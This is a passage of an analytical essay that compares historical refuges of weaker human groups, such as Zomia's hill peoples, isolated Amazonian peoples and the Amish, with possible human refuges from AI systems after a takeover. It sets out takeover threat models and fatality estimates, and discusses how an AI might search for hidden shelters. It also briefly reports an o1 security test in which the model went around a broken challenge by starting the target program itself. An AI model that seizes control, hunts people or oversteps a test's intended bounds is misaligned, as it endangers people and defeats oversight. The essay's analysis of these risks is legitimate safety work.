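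Historians objected quickly. In 2010 the *Journal of Global History* published a special issue in which every contributor assessed the book, as the editors explain in *Zomia and beyond* (2010). Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, closed the issue with *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010). He thought Scott had exaggerated both the number of people who fled the valleys and the kingdoms' dependence on captured labor. He also compared Zomia with the interior of Borneo, where people shifted their fields and spoke many local languages much as the hill peoples did, although they had no strong lowland state to flee. Steep, forested land might therefore produce such societies by itself. New Mandala's *Review of Art of Not Being Governed* (2010) valued the book more for its questions than its answers, and expected careful readers to remain skeptical.

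These objections weaken Scott's account of why hill societies took the form they did. They do less to weaken the simpler claim that lowland rulers struggled to control the hills, which holds whether people moved there to escape or had always lived there. Scott limited his argument to the period before about 1950. After the Second World War, all-weather roads, railways, telephones and aircraft let governments rule from a distance, and the difficulty of the climb no longer gave people much protection.

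### Reserves for isolated peoples

Some Indigenous peoples of the Amazon are isolated because their ancestors also fled. According to the anthropologist Glenn Shepard, cited in *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026), rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples between about 1895 and 1912, and some groups have avoided all outsiders since. Their protection increasingly depends on the law of the society they fled.

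Counts of these groups differ because few of them have been confirmed. Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, lists 115 records and has confirmed 29 of them. Vaz (2024), writing for the United Nations, cites 189 records in seven South American countries, but the states concerned recognize only 61 of them. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaign group Survival International, counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil.

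Brazil's policy is to guard the territory of isolated groups without forcing contact. Funai monitors the forest by satellite, puts health checkpoints on access routes, and can restrict the use of land whose boundaries the state has not yet fixed. It does not run aid projects for isolated groups. Oliveira cites a study that places them in 54 Indigenous territories and 24 conservation areas, with eight more records on unprotected land.

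Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, pointed out that this policy assumes isolated groups are healthy and numerous enough to last. To check this without contact, they used satellite images to track the garden clearings of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, reported evidence from clearings and fires that isolated populations were growing. The method relies on gardens, so it cannot track groups that live only by hunting and gathering.

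Contact is dangerous even when it is friendly, because isolated people have little immunity to common infections. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* found that most surviving peoples lost over 80 percent of their population after contact, and estimated that a population needs about 100 people to be viable. An 80 percent loss would reduce the Mashco Piro of Peru from around 750 people (Heath 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory*) to 150, and the uncontacted Awá of eastern Brazil from about 100 (an estimate by Survival International) to 20.

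In November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a village in the Arariboia territory. They apparently asked a government team for yams and took them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Nobody knows why they came. Illegal loggers and hunters have been entering the territory for decades, and people have cleared much of the surrounding forest.

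Survival International reports that logging threatens nearly 65 percent of uncontacted groups, mining more than 40 percent, and drug gangs more than 30 percent. It warns that almost half of the groups could be gone within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, who heads an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he lacked the information to endorse that forecast, though he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point. Survival International campaigns on the issue, and it is easier to document the threats than to predict how quickly they will kill.

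Legal protection also depends on governments that gain little from it. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* cites critics who say that politicians neglect isolated peoples because they do not vote and because loggers, miners and oil companies want their land. At the end of October 2026, Peru again refused to enlarge the Madre de Dios reserve, where the Mashco Piro live. Sierra Praeli (2026), in *Perú*, reports that the government set up the reserve in 2002 and has still not brought its status into line with a 2006 protection law. Along the border between Peru and Brazil, a study described by the Centro de Trabalho Indigenista (2026) found extractive industries moving into a corridor of more than 16 million hectares that has the world's largest concentration of isolated peoples.

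### Treaty land in North America

The Black Hills of South Dakota show how quickly a formal promise can fail. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States reserved a large territory that included the hills for the Sioux and promised them its "absolute and undisturbed use". Any later transfer of the land required the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the hills, and miners rushed in. The government soon stopped trying to keep them out, and after a war in 1876 it withheld food rations until the Sioux agreed to sell. About a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the hills anyway in February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty.

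The United States also harmed tribes through its own laws and court rulings. An 1887 law divided many reservations into family plots and opened the remaining land to settlers, and Indigenous landholdings shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe without the tribe's consent.

The broken promises kept some legal force. In 1980 the same court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, with interest from 1877. The Sioux have refused the money, now more than a billion dollars, because they want the land. In 2020 the court decided that the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed for purposes of criminal law, since Congress had never clearly abolished it. The treaties did not protect the land once it became valuable, but the Sioux and the Creek survived as peoples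 and could still invoke the treaties in court a century later.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group who settled in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century, live within a stronger economy than their own. They travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Their North American population grew 32 percent, from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026).

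Almost all of this growth comes from within. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as adults. With five children and 85 percent retention, every two parents add 4.25 adult members, so each generation is about twice the size of the last. Elizabethtown College gives a doubling time of about 20 years, and *How Do I Count Thee?* found similar figures when it counted households, congregations and settlements separately. The college's own estimates since 2017 imply a slightly longer doubling time of about 22 years. The latest year's increase alone implies 28 years, but one year's estimate is too rough to show a trend.

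The Amish spread by founding new communities. In the year to June 2026 they started 43 settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved. Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland, nonfarm work, and rural isolation among their reasons for moving. Because they buy their land and sell goods to their neighbors, their expansion displaces nobody by force, and the neighbors have reason to welcome it.

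American law has excused the Amish from several rules that would have broken up their communities. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the federal pension and insurance system, because their church expects members to look after one another. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school past the eighth grade, partly because the group had long supported itself. But in 1982 the court refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying Social Security taxes for his workers, and Congress had to pass another law in 1988 to widen the exemption.

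These exemptions probably help the Amish keep their children in the community, but nobody can observe how the Amish would have fared without them. Because Amish families are large, the population would have grown even if far fewer children had stayed. If only half had stayed, five children per couple would still have yielded 2.5 adults for every two parents.

### What kept the stronger side out

| Group | How long | What held the stronger side back | What changed |
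|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine–Meuse wetland people | About 3,000 years | Ground that suited early farming badly | Newcomers who could live there |
| Upland peoples of Southeast Asia | Up to 2,000 years, by Scott's account | The cost of moving soldiers and grain uphill | Roads, aircraft and telephones |
| Isolated peoples of the Amazon | Over a century | Distance, and later law | Demand for timber, gold and land |
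| Sioux in the Black Hills | Under nine years of treaty protection | A treaty | The discovery of gold |
| Amish | About 300 years in North America | Property rights, exemptions and useful trade | Still growing |

The groups that survived longest did so because their land was worth little to the stronger side. This protection failed when the land became more valuable, as in the Black Hills after gold was found there, or when the stronger side acquired tools that made difficult land usable, as in Zomia and the tsetse belt. As in the two-habitat lottery, the stronger side's progress inside the refuge mattered more than its progress elsewhere. The hill peoples of Zomia stayed independent for centuries while the valley kingdoms grew richer and more populous, but roads ended that independence within a few decades.

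Mobility protected the hill peoples and the isolated Amazonian groups as long as they had somewhere to go. The Awá of Arariboia now have little forest left to retreat into.

Restraint matters most where the land is valuable and easy to reach, but it is also hardest to maintain there. Brazil spends money on checkpoints and patrols to keep its citizens out of Indigenous land, and some still get in. Restraint toward the Amish is easier. They make up about a tenth of one percent of the American population, pay for their land, and ask to be excused from a few rules. We don't know whether the exemptions would stay as generous if the Amish were a tenth of the country.

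Trade helped some groups and endangered others. For the Amish, it pays for new farms and gives their neighbors a reason to want them there, while for an isolated people a single exchange of goods can bring an epidemic. In the wetlands, exchange with farmers seems to have strengthened the foragers by bringing them new skills. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, and in most of them several causes acted together.

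### The groups that are missing

All five groups survived long enough for someone to study them. *Crash and rebound* shows how much this selection matters because it also counts the societies that died out, about 75 percent of Indigenous societies in the Brazilian Amazon. After their populations collapsed, the surviving societies typically grew by about 4 percent a year, which doubles a population in 18 years and is slightly faster than the Amish grow. Someone who looked only at those survivors today would see the recoveries and miss the extinctions.

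Suppose that 100 societies of 1,000 people each met outsiders, 75 disappeared, and each of the other 25 lost 80 percent of its members, leaving 5,000 of the original 100,000 people. If each surviving society then grew by 4 percent a year, it would be back to 1,000 people after about 41 years, but the total would still be only a quarter of what it had been. Most such disappearances left no record, but the last member of one people in southwestern Amazonia, known to outsiders as Tanaru, died in 2022 after decades alone.

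Whether a group outlasted its neighbors also depends on what one counts. The wetland people lost their distinct ancestry after 2500 BCE, but some of it passed into the Bell Beaker population and from there into Britain. Many hill peoples keep their languages while paying taxes to a state. The Sioux lost the Black Hills but kept their nation. An ecologist recording occupied patches would count some of these cases as survival and others as extinction, and would miss what the people involved cared about most.

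In every case both sides were human, which shaped the outcome in ways that would be impossible between competing species. Farmers' daughters could join forager bands and raise children there. Hill peoples and valley peoples could trade, and a fugitive could become a subject again. The Amish and the Sioux could argue before judges who shared enough of their ideas about promises, property and religious conscience to rule for them at least some of the time. Being the same species also exposed the Amazonian peoples to their greatest danger, because the diseases that killed most of them spread from one human group to another.

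## Physical refuges from a more capable AI

Roads and aircraft ended the independence of Zomia because soldiers no longer had to carry their food uphill. AI systems don't need food or catch malaria, so terrain that protected people from other people may not protect them from AI. Whether any terrain would protect people depends on what AI systems need, how they spread, and what could make them give up a site.

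This section considers a scenario in which AI systems run their own power plants, factories and machines, win any direct contest with people for a site, and answer to no human owner. Nothing like that exists in late 2026, since people still own and maintain the chips and power lines that AI uses, but some researchers expect it soon. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*), gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports his estimate that if development continues at full speed, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as one citizen is to stop the US military.

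### Patches, colonists and local extinction

A patch here is a site with land, power and materials that can hold either a human community or an AI installation, such as a data center, mine or solar farm. Both do best on flat, accessible ground near water and a power line.

Colonization requires both copying software, which takes moments, and building on new ground, which is much slower. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how people might live under much more capable AI, lists the ability to make any number of copies of a mind at trivial cost among AI's main advantages. But a copy can run only on chips that already exist.

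Building times vary widely. In 2024 xAI fitted out a data center with 100,000 processors in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days. The chipmaker TSMC began its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started mass production there at the end of 2024. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia each took more than ten years. Solar power can be faster to build. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* quotes a December 2024 industry study that found off-grid solar in the US Southwest likely to be faster than most other ways of powering data centers. Robots have since nearly doubled the speed of panel installation at sites in California, according to an April 2026 item in Future Timeline's *Energy & the Environment*.

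An AI population that had to supply itself could spread only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which today is probably chipmaking. A data center that imports its chips resembles a sink because it depends on supplies from elsewhere.

Local extinction happens when an AI installation stops working and nothing replaces it, for example after a flood or when a mine runs out of ore. This may be rare, because a burnt-out data center needs only new chips and a backup of its software, whereas a valley whose last animal dies stays empty until colonists arrive. Displacement would mean machines clearing a town or diverting its river or electricity. Under pre-emption, people would keep a site as long as they lived there, however useful it was to AI.

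### Living by moving

Nobody knows the rates for an AI population, but invented ones illustrate the problem. Suppose each AI site seeds one new site every two years (c₁ = 0.5) and lasts 20 years before something empties it (m = 0.05). AI then settles at 90 percent of all sites. If AI can evict people, and human settlements also last 20 years when left alone, the patch model's threshold for human persistence is c₁²/m = 0.5²/0.05 = 5. Each human settlement would have to found five new ones every year, and AI would evict it after about two years on average.

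The Amish, who spread faster than most human groups, have more than 600 settlements and founded 43 in the year to June 2026. That is about 0.07 per existing settlement, one-seventieth of the required rate. If better maintenance let AI sites last 40 years, each human settlement would need to found 10.5 new ones a year. Slower or rarer eviction lowers the required rate, but not below the AI's own rate of 0.5 as long as both sides' sites last equally long.

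If people spread at the Amish rate and sites last 20 years, people could survive by colonizing only if each AI site seeded no more than one new site every 17 years. AI would then hold only about 15 percent of the ground. Machines that barely replace themselves do not fit any description of a runaway AI industry, although they might fit an AI industry that never learned to make its own chips.

Under strict pre-emption, the side with the higher ratio of colonization to local extinction wins. AI's ratio in the example is 10. People colonizing at the Amish rate would exceed that if their settlements lasted more than 143 years, and many towns are much older. So a slow colonizer that never abandons a place could in principle outlast a fast one that often does. This works only if something stops AI from taking occupied sites. Nothing physical would, but law and property rights might, as long as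 AI respected them.

People would also need to be able to use what AI leaves behind. A weed can grow in the gap a dead tree leaves, but a worked-out mine or a field without topsoil may not support anyone. People would also have to cross ground that AI holds to reach each gap, as California's native plants must cross land that grasses have taken over.

Identical copies of software share the same flaws, so a single fault or attack could stop a large share of AI sites at once. In the patch model, sites empty independently, so it leaves this out. Such a collapse might help people by opening more land than ordinary breakdowns would, but only if some people were still alive when it happened. By the arithmetic above, moving would not have been enough to keep them alive until then.

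### A treeline for machines

In 2026, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi made the most explicit ecological case for a physical refuge in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He starts from Gause's *Paramecium* experiments and accepts that AI systems would win a contest with people for the same resources. He expects the contest to be over land, because AI would run on solar power and people use most of their land to grow food. In the extreme case, solar panels would cover the planet and nothing biological would survive.

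Bardi thinks a boundary could prevent this. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude the cold makes it hard for them to move nutrients between roots and leaves. Grass is short enough to avoid this problem, so it grows above the treeline. He argues that solar power has a similar boundary, since panels do best on flat, dry, sunny land such as the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They do worse in wet tropical forest, where clouds block 40 to 60 percent of the light, as well as above about 60 degrees of latitude, on cloudy coasts and in monsoon belts. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people.

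Bardi admits that AI could cover this land too, but he expects AI to leave it alone because space offers more solar power. A panel in space at the Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Allowing for other losses, Bardi puts the advantage at ten to fifteen times. He therefore expects AI to move into orbit, draw metals from the Moon, Mars and asteroids, and keep only some mining and solar power on Earth.

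The comparison with trees is weaker than it looks, because clouds only reduce a solar panel's output, whereas a tree cannot grow at all above the treeline, just as the barnacle *Balanus* cannot live on the dry upper shore. Germany is cloudy, yet it had installed more than 100 gigawatts of panels by 2025. A good German hectare of wheat yields about eight tonnes of grain a year, enough food energy for some 30 people, or 3.6 kilowatts on average. Panels on the same hectare would deliver an average of about 110 kilowatts. Even on land that Bardi classes as poor for solar power, anyone who wanted energy would get about thirty times as much by displacing the farmer and installing panels.

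Bardi's cloudy land is thus a partial refuge at best, and AI could expand into it using power sources other than sunlight. Bardi expects people in the north to live on wind and geothermal energy, which AI could also use. Cold air also makes computers easier to cool, which is one reason companies already build data centers in Iceland and Scandinavia. His geography is inconsistent too. He counts the wet tropics as part of the refuge, but later gives people the temperate and polar regions and leaves the equatorial ones to AI.

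Growth is a bigger problem for the argument than geography. Data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's total and an average of 47 gigawatts. At Bardi's 200 watts per square metre, panels that convert a fifth of the light would supply that from about 1,200 square kilometers of desert. The Sahara is almost 8,000 times as large, so it has room for about thirteen doublings of electricity use. After four more, the panels would need more than all the ice-free land on Earth. If AI preferred sunny ground, it would reach the cloudy land last but cover it within a single doubling, because doubling from the other 60 to 70 percent would require more land than exists.

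Human survival then depends on AI moving its growth into space before it runs short of good land on Earth. Early space industry would depend on the Earth's mines and factories, so demand for land would probably rise before it fell. Moving to space also would not empty the Earth, because when software is copied to a new place, the original stays where it was. In the biofilms that Holt and colleagues studied, by contrast, weaker bacteria survived because the dominant species left and made room. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to people could use both the Sun and the living world, and would use any source that yields more energy than it takes to collect.

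The refuge would also be uncomfortable. Bardi thinks people and then AI would have mined most of what is worth mining, so the survivors would have to recycle materials from the ruins, with a smaller population and perhaps a mainly agricultural life. He hopes AI would want to trade with them and would keep the climate stable, because living cells may make some compounds more efficiently than anything in space can. He calls his closing remarks on mercy and benevolence highly speculative.

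### Heat and air cross the border

Even if no machine entered the refuge, its air and temperature would depend on what AI did elsewhere. Almost all the energy that computers and factories use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and this waste heat hardly affects the global climate. If nuclear plants or power beamed down from space raised energy use 25-fold, or just under five doublings, the extra heat would come to about 1 watt for every square metre of the planet, which would cause roughly 0.8 °C of warming by the usual estimates of climate response. At 250 times today's use, or about eight doublings, a simple extension of the same estimate gives about 8 °C. Solar power on the ground adds less heat, because sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand.

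Computing in orbit would avoid much of this, so in that respect Bardi's migration to space would protect the refuge. But AI would have little reason of its own to keep the Earth's surface habitable. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the AI safety website AISafety.info, mentions data centers that scorch the surface with waste heat, and an Earth cooled close to absolute zero because computing is more efficient in the cold. *Chthamalus* is safe on the upper shore because *Balanus* cannot change the tide, but a large enough industry could change the conditions that make a refuge habitable, perhaps without anyone intending it.

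### The price of leaving people alone

Bardi's refuge depends on AI having something better to do. A more common argument is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not need the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against it in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), republished.

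Yudkowsky imagines AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so AI would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap that kept the Earth lit. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky gives as $170 billion, is $77, yet a stranger who asks Arnault for $77 will not usually get it. Likewise, the loss being small would not lead AI to leave the gap unless it wanted the Earth to stay lit.

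People might instead be able to pay for their sunlight through trade. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labor to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. To have 30 of each without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, they need 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that Sylvania's labor is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay. The German hectare suggests that people's work might likewise be worth less than the resources they need to live,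 unless they can make something that AI values highly and cannot get elsewhere with fewer resources.

Yudkowsky also expects at least some AI systems to keep expanding, because companies build AI to solve hard problems. An AI that settled for a few panels in the woods would be a commercial failure, so its developer would build another. He points to a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 found that the program it had to break into had failed to start. The model found another way in, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer.

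Critics of this view mostly accept his figures. Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, estimated that AI would gain somewhere between a billionth, which is close to Yudkowsky's estimate, and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. But he disputed that AI would care so little about people. Humanity would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on preserving nature or on sparing people it hardly cares about. He argued that minds produced by a messy training process probably have messy preferences, and that even a faint preference for human survival would outweigh such a small gain. A faint dislike of people would be enough to tip the decision toward killing them.

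Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this reply. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems, ones that act against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. Keeping people alive through the industrial expansion that follows would probably delay it by less than a month and use well below a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. AI might accept this because it cares slightly about people, or because others, such as aliens it meets later, would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that at least a small motivation of this kind exists, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that it exists and suffices.

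He adds that people could also die because killing large numbers might make a takeover easier, or because some AI systems might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, which he counts as death. He estimates that if a takeover happened, about half of all people alive would die and the chance of complete extinction would be about 25 percent.

An AI that cares slightly about people might still be unwilling to spend a billionth of its resources on them. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches rather than spending 1 percent of the grocery budget on apples, and an AI with a weak liking for people could likewise choose the extra galaxy every time. Greenblatt replied that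 he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a billionth of whatever it has, even after learning that it is extremely rich. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Other readers thought people were a poor guide to the preferences of an advanced AI, and nobody in the exchange had a way to settle the question.

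Yudkowsky and Soares raise a separate objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could care about people slightly and in the wrong way. It might preserve a version of humanity edited to its taste, much as people who love nature might still edit out mosquitoes that kill children. It might treat all animals as nearly equal and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Greenblatt's figures allow for something similar, because the ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources do not preserve their habitat. An AI might use up to a billionth of its resources to spare the Earth, but perhaps only a trillionth to store people's minds as software. A slightly motivated AI could destroy the biosphere and keep the survivors in a shelter, which would not be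 a refuge in the ecological sense because they could not maintain themselves there.

Competition among AI systems could greatly increase what an AI gives up by sparing people. If an AI economy doubles every six months, a system that pauses growth for one month to spare people loses almost nothing in the long run, but it ends up 11 percent smaller than a rival that did not pause. If the economy doubles every two months, the gap is 29 percent. Such a gap could decide a war between AI systems. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and Greenblatt also lists it among the cases in which a small motivation to spare people fails to protect them. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, leaving little time for such a war. Competition is the gravest threat to a refuge that depends on restraint, because an AI system that leaves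 land to people falls behind one that doesn't.

Restraint would also have to last. *Permanent Disempowerment* argues that even minimal concern could protect people indefinitely, provided AI systems can keep their own values and their successors' values from drifting. *Epistle to the Successor*, an essay addressed to a future AI, gives a different reason for restraint. Such an AI will know far more later, so it should avoid destroying things it cannot easily restore, including the biosphere. This is a reason to keep living things until AI understands them well, which may not take long, and some of that knowledge might come from samples. It is a weaker reason to keep billions of people on a third of the land.

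### How many would live

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that few takeovers would end with half of humanity alive. He doubts that billions of people would die without resisting as a side effect of the AI's industry. If the oceans began to heat up, people would fight, and either they would defeat the AI or it would have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they collapse, after which losses multiply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the rest kill everyone on board. Overall, he gives a 63 percent chance that AI kills less than 1 percent of people, 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and 29 percent that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

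The airliner comparison describes a single impact and may not apply to an industrial expansion that lasts years. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly while people can still do damage. Greenblatt suspects that a careful AI would gain little from mass killing if it could gain control gradually, and he notes that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Some of his readers answered that coup leaders keep the population alive because they want subjects to rule over, which an AI would not need.

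None of these percentages is based on measurement, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The range is still informative, because these writers have all thought carefully about the problem, and none expects people to hold territory by strength. In their accounts, people survive a takeover because AI wants them alive, because someone rewards it for sparing them, or because killing them isn't worth the trouble. Wells quotes Christiano as saying in a November 2026 lecture that it is reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterward if they could not keep their environment habitable.

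### Shelters and an enemy that searches

It is unclear whether a few thousand well-hidden people could outlast an AI takeover, but researchers have studied shelters for other catastrophes. In 2015 Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra proposed that the best shelters would not depend on the Earth's surface. They could be underground, under water or eventually in space, and their occupants would later rebuild civilization. Nick Beckstead argued the same year that purpose-built shelters would add little, because remote communities, submarines and existing bunkers already provide much of the protection. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top.

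These proposals suit disasters that end. Soot from a nuclear war settles after some years, and an epidemic ends when too few people are left to infect. A shelter works like the dormant seeds of a desert plant, which help the plant only if good years return. If an AI economy kept growing, conditions outside the shelter would not recover. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the chances of human extinction, one participant wrote that the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that people in remote places might survive a nuclear or biological attack, and that AI might not bother to hunt them down. But industrial growth would reach them later, because neither distance nor immunity would protect them from it.

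If an AI ignored people, shelters and remote islands could help them survive the violence of its takeover. How long these refuges kept helping would depend on how far the AI's industry spread and whether it altered the air and climate.

An AI that wants people dead is a different kind of threat, because it would look for them. A shelter that grows its own food would give off enough heat to reveal its location. A person needs about 116 watts of food energy, which takes 5.8 kilowatts of electricity if lamps and crops turn 2 percent of it into food. For 5,000 people, the number below which the tournament counted humanity as extinct, that is 29 megawatts, all of which becomes heat that the shelter must release into rock, water or air. Stored food avoids most of the heat, but 5,000 people eat about 1,200 tonnes of dry food a year, and someone has to deliver it beforehand without leaving records.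 Living off the land is no safer, because gardens can be seen from space, and Walker and colleagues used satellite images to count those of isolated Amazonian groups.

Building many shelters extends survival less than one might expect. If each hidden shelter has a 10 percent chance of being found each year, an average of only half a shelter out of a hundred would remain hidden after fifty years. At 1 percent a year, about sixty would remain after fifty years and fewer than one after five hundred. A community that must stay hidden forever needs the chance of discovery to be almost zero, or to keep falling even as the searchers' instruments improve.

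AI's decision to search for hidden people may depend on what they do. According to AISafety.info, the argument that AI would overlook remote survivors holds only while they pose no threat and do not start to rebuild civilization, which is what Baum and his colleagues wanted shelters for. Soares thinks AI would have reason to act even sooner, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them may be easier than guarding against that. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that several AI guards per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person, so an AI with even a weak reason to keep people alive could watch them instead. People guarded this way would survive, but only on ground that AI controlled.

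## Institutional refuges: laws, property and markets that keep a place for humans

An institutional refuge is an activity, territory or market that people keep for themselves by law, property, contract or custom. Such rules might keep machines off human land, though nothing in nature does so in the way that the falling tide keeps *Balanus* off the upper shore. AI does badly in the refuge only because people enforce the rules, so the refuge ends if they stop. As in the two-habitat lottery, it also fails if it is too small to support the people who depend on it, or if AI's handicap inside it shrinks.

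### Jobs reserved for people

An Illinois law of August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Since January 2026, Illinois has also required a qualified human instructor for community college courses, and Oregon has barred titles such as "registered nurse" for AI agents. It is too early to know how well these laws work. The Illinois therapy law covers services that someone offers as therapy, so a resident can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

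Unions have won similar limits by contract. About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their new contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and ties new machinery to agreed staffing levels. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008, and some terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless vehicles and automated cranes. Both coasts handle the same kinds of ships and containers, so the contracts probably explain much of the difference in automation. But the East and Gulf Coast contract covers less than 0.03 percent of the American workforce.

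Older rules show how long such protection can last. Oregon banned self-service gas stations in 1951 and kept the ban for 72 years, although any driver could have worked the pump. American railroads agreed in 1937 to keep firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no boiler fire for them to tend. In 1963 an arbitration board let the railroads eliminate about 90 percent of these jobs in freight and yard service. The gas station rule probably lasted longer partly because it cost each driver a few cents, while the firemen cost a small number of companies a great deal of money.

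In the lottery model, the stronger species could improve enormously outside the refuge with little harm to its rival. Institutional refuges lack this protection, because customers compare what they get with what they could have had. If a therapist charges $150 a session and an AI service would charge $15, a rule reserving therapy for humans costs the client $135. A further tenfold cut in the AI's price would add only $13.50, and the total could never exceed $150, but the loss from forgoing a better service has no such limit. Reserving work for humans is therefore hardest to defend where quality matters most. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

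The number of jobs reserved for humans can also shrink while the rule stays in force. Suppose a law requires a licensed person to sign each case. If AI prepares the cases so well that one person can sign as many as fifty did before, the law protects only one job in fifty.

### Customers who want a human

Custom protects some human work without any law. Chess programs have been stronger than the best players for about two decades, yet people still follow human championships. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, argue that the value of sport comes from human struggle, achievement and connection. They therefore find it hard to imagine an AI equivalent of an athlete's work.

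Live music is a more mixed case. *Will I still have a job*, a blog post, notes that machines have played the piano for more than a century and people still pay to hear pianists in person. But sound films put most American cinema musicians out of work within a few years of 1927, and the remaining demand for human performers supported far fewer of them.

*Creative destruction* (October 2026) reports a market experiment that found no consumer preference for human-made games. Amateurs and professionals designed games that competed with games made entirely by AI. The AI games did better than both groups' games, even when the researchers made clear which games people had made. Neither a "human-made" label nor telling consumers that the money would go to the game's maker raised what they would pay. The designers had enjoyed the work and had not expected to lose. The researchers point out that GDP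 would record the cheaper or better games but not the designers' loss.

Players don't see a game's maker as they play, whereas a concert audience sees the pianist, so the result may not extend to performances or personal care. It is probably relevant to the many goods whose makers the buyer never meets.

Markets for human work also need customers with money. Pianists and athletes can entertain one another, but they have to buy food and electricity from others. Unless AI systems pay for human performances, the money for those purchases has to come from people's other income.

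### What human work would earn

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, examined what becomes of the gains from trade in Yudkowsky's hot dog example when AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. In his model, the amount of a task that gets done is

L + Q/α

where L is the human labor spent on it, Q is the computing power, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. A person's work is then worth the computing power that it frees for other uses. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, no employer has reason to pay the nurse more than $40 for it.

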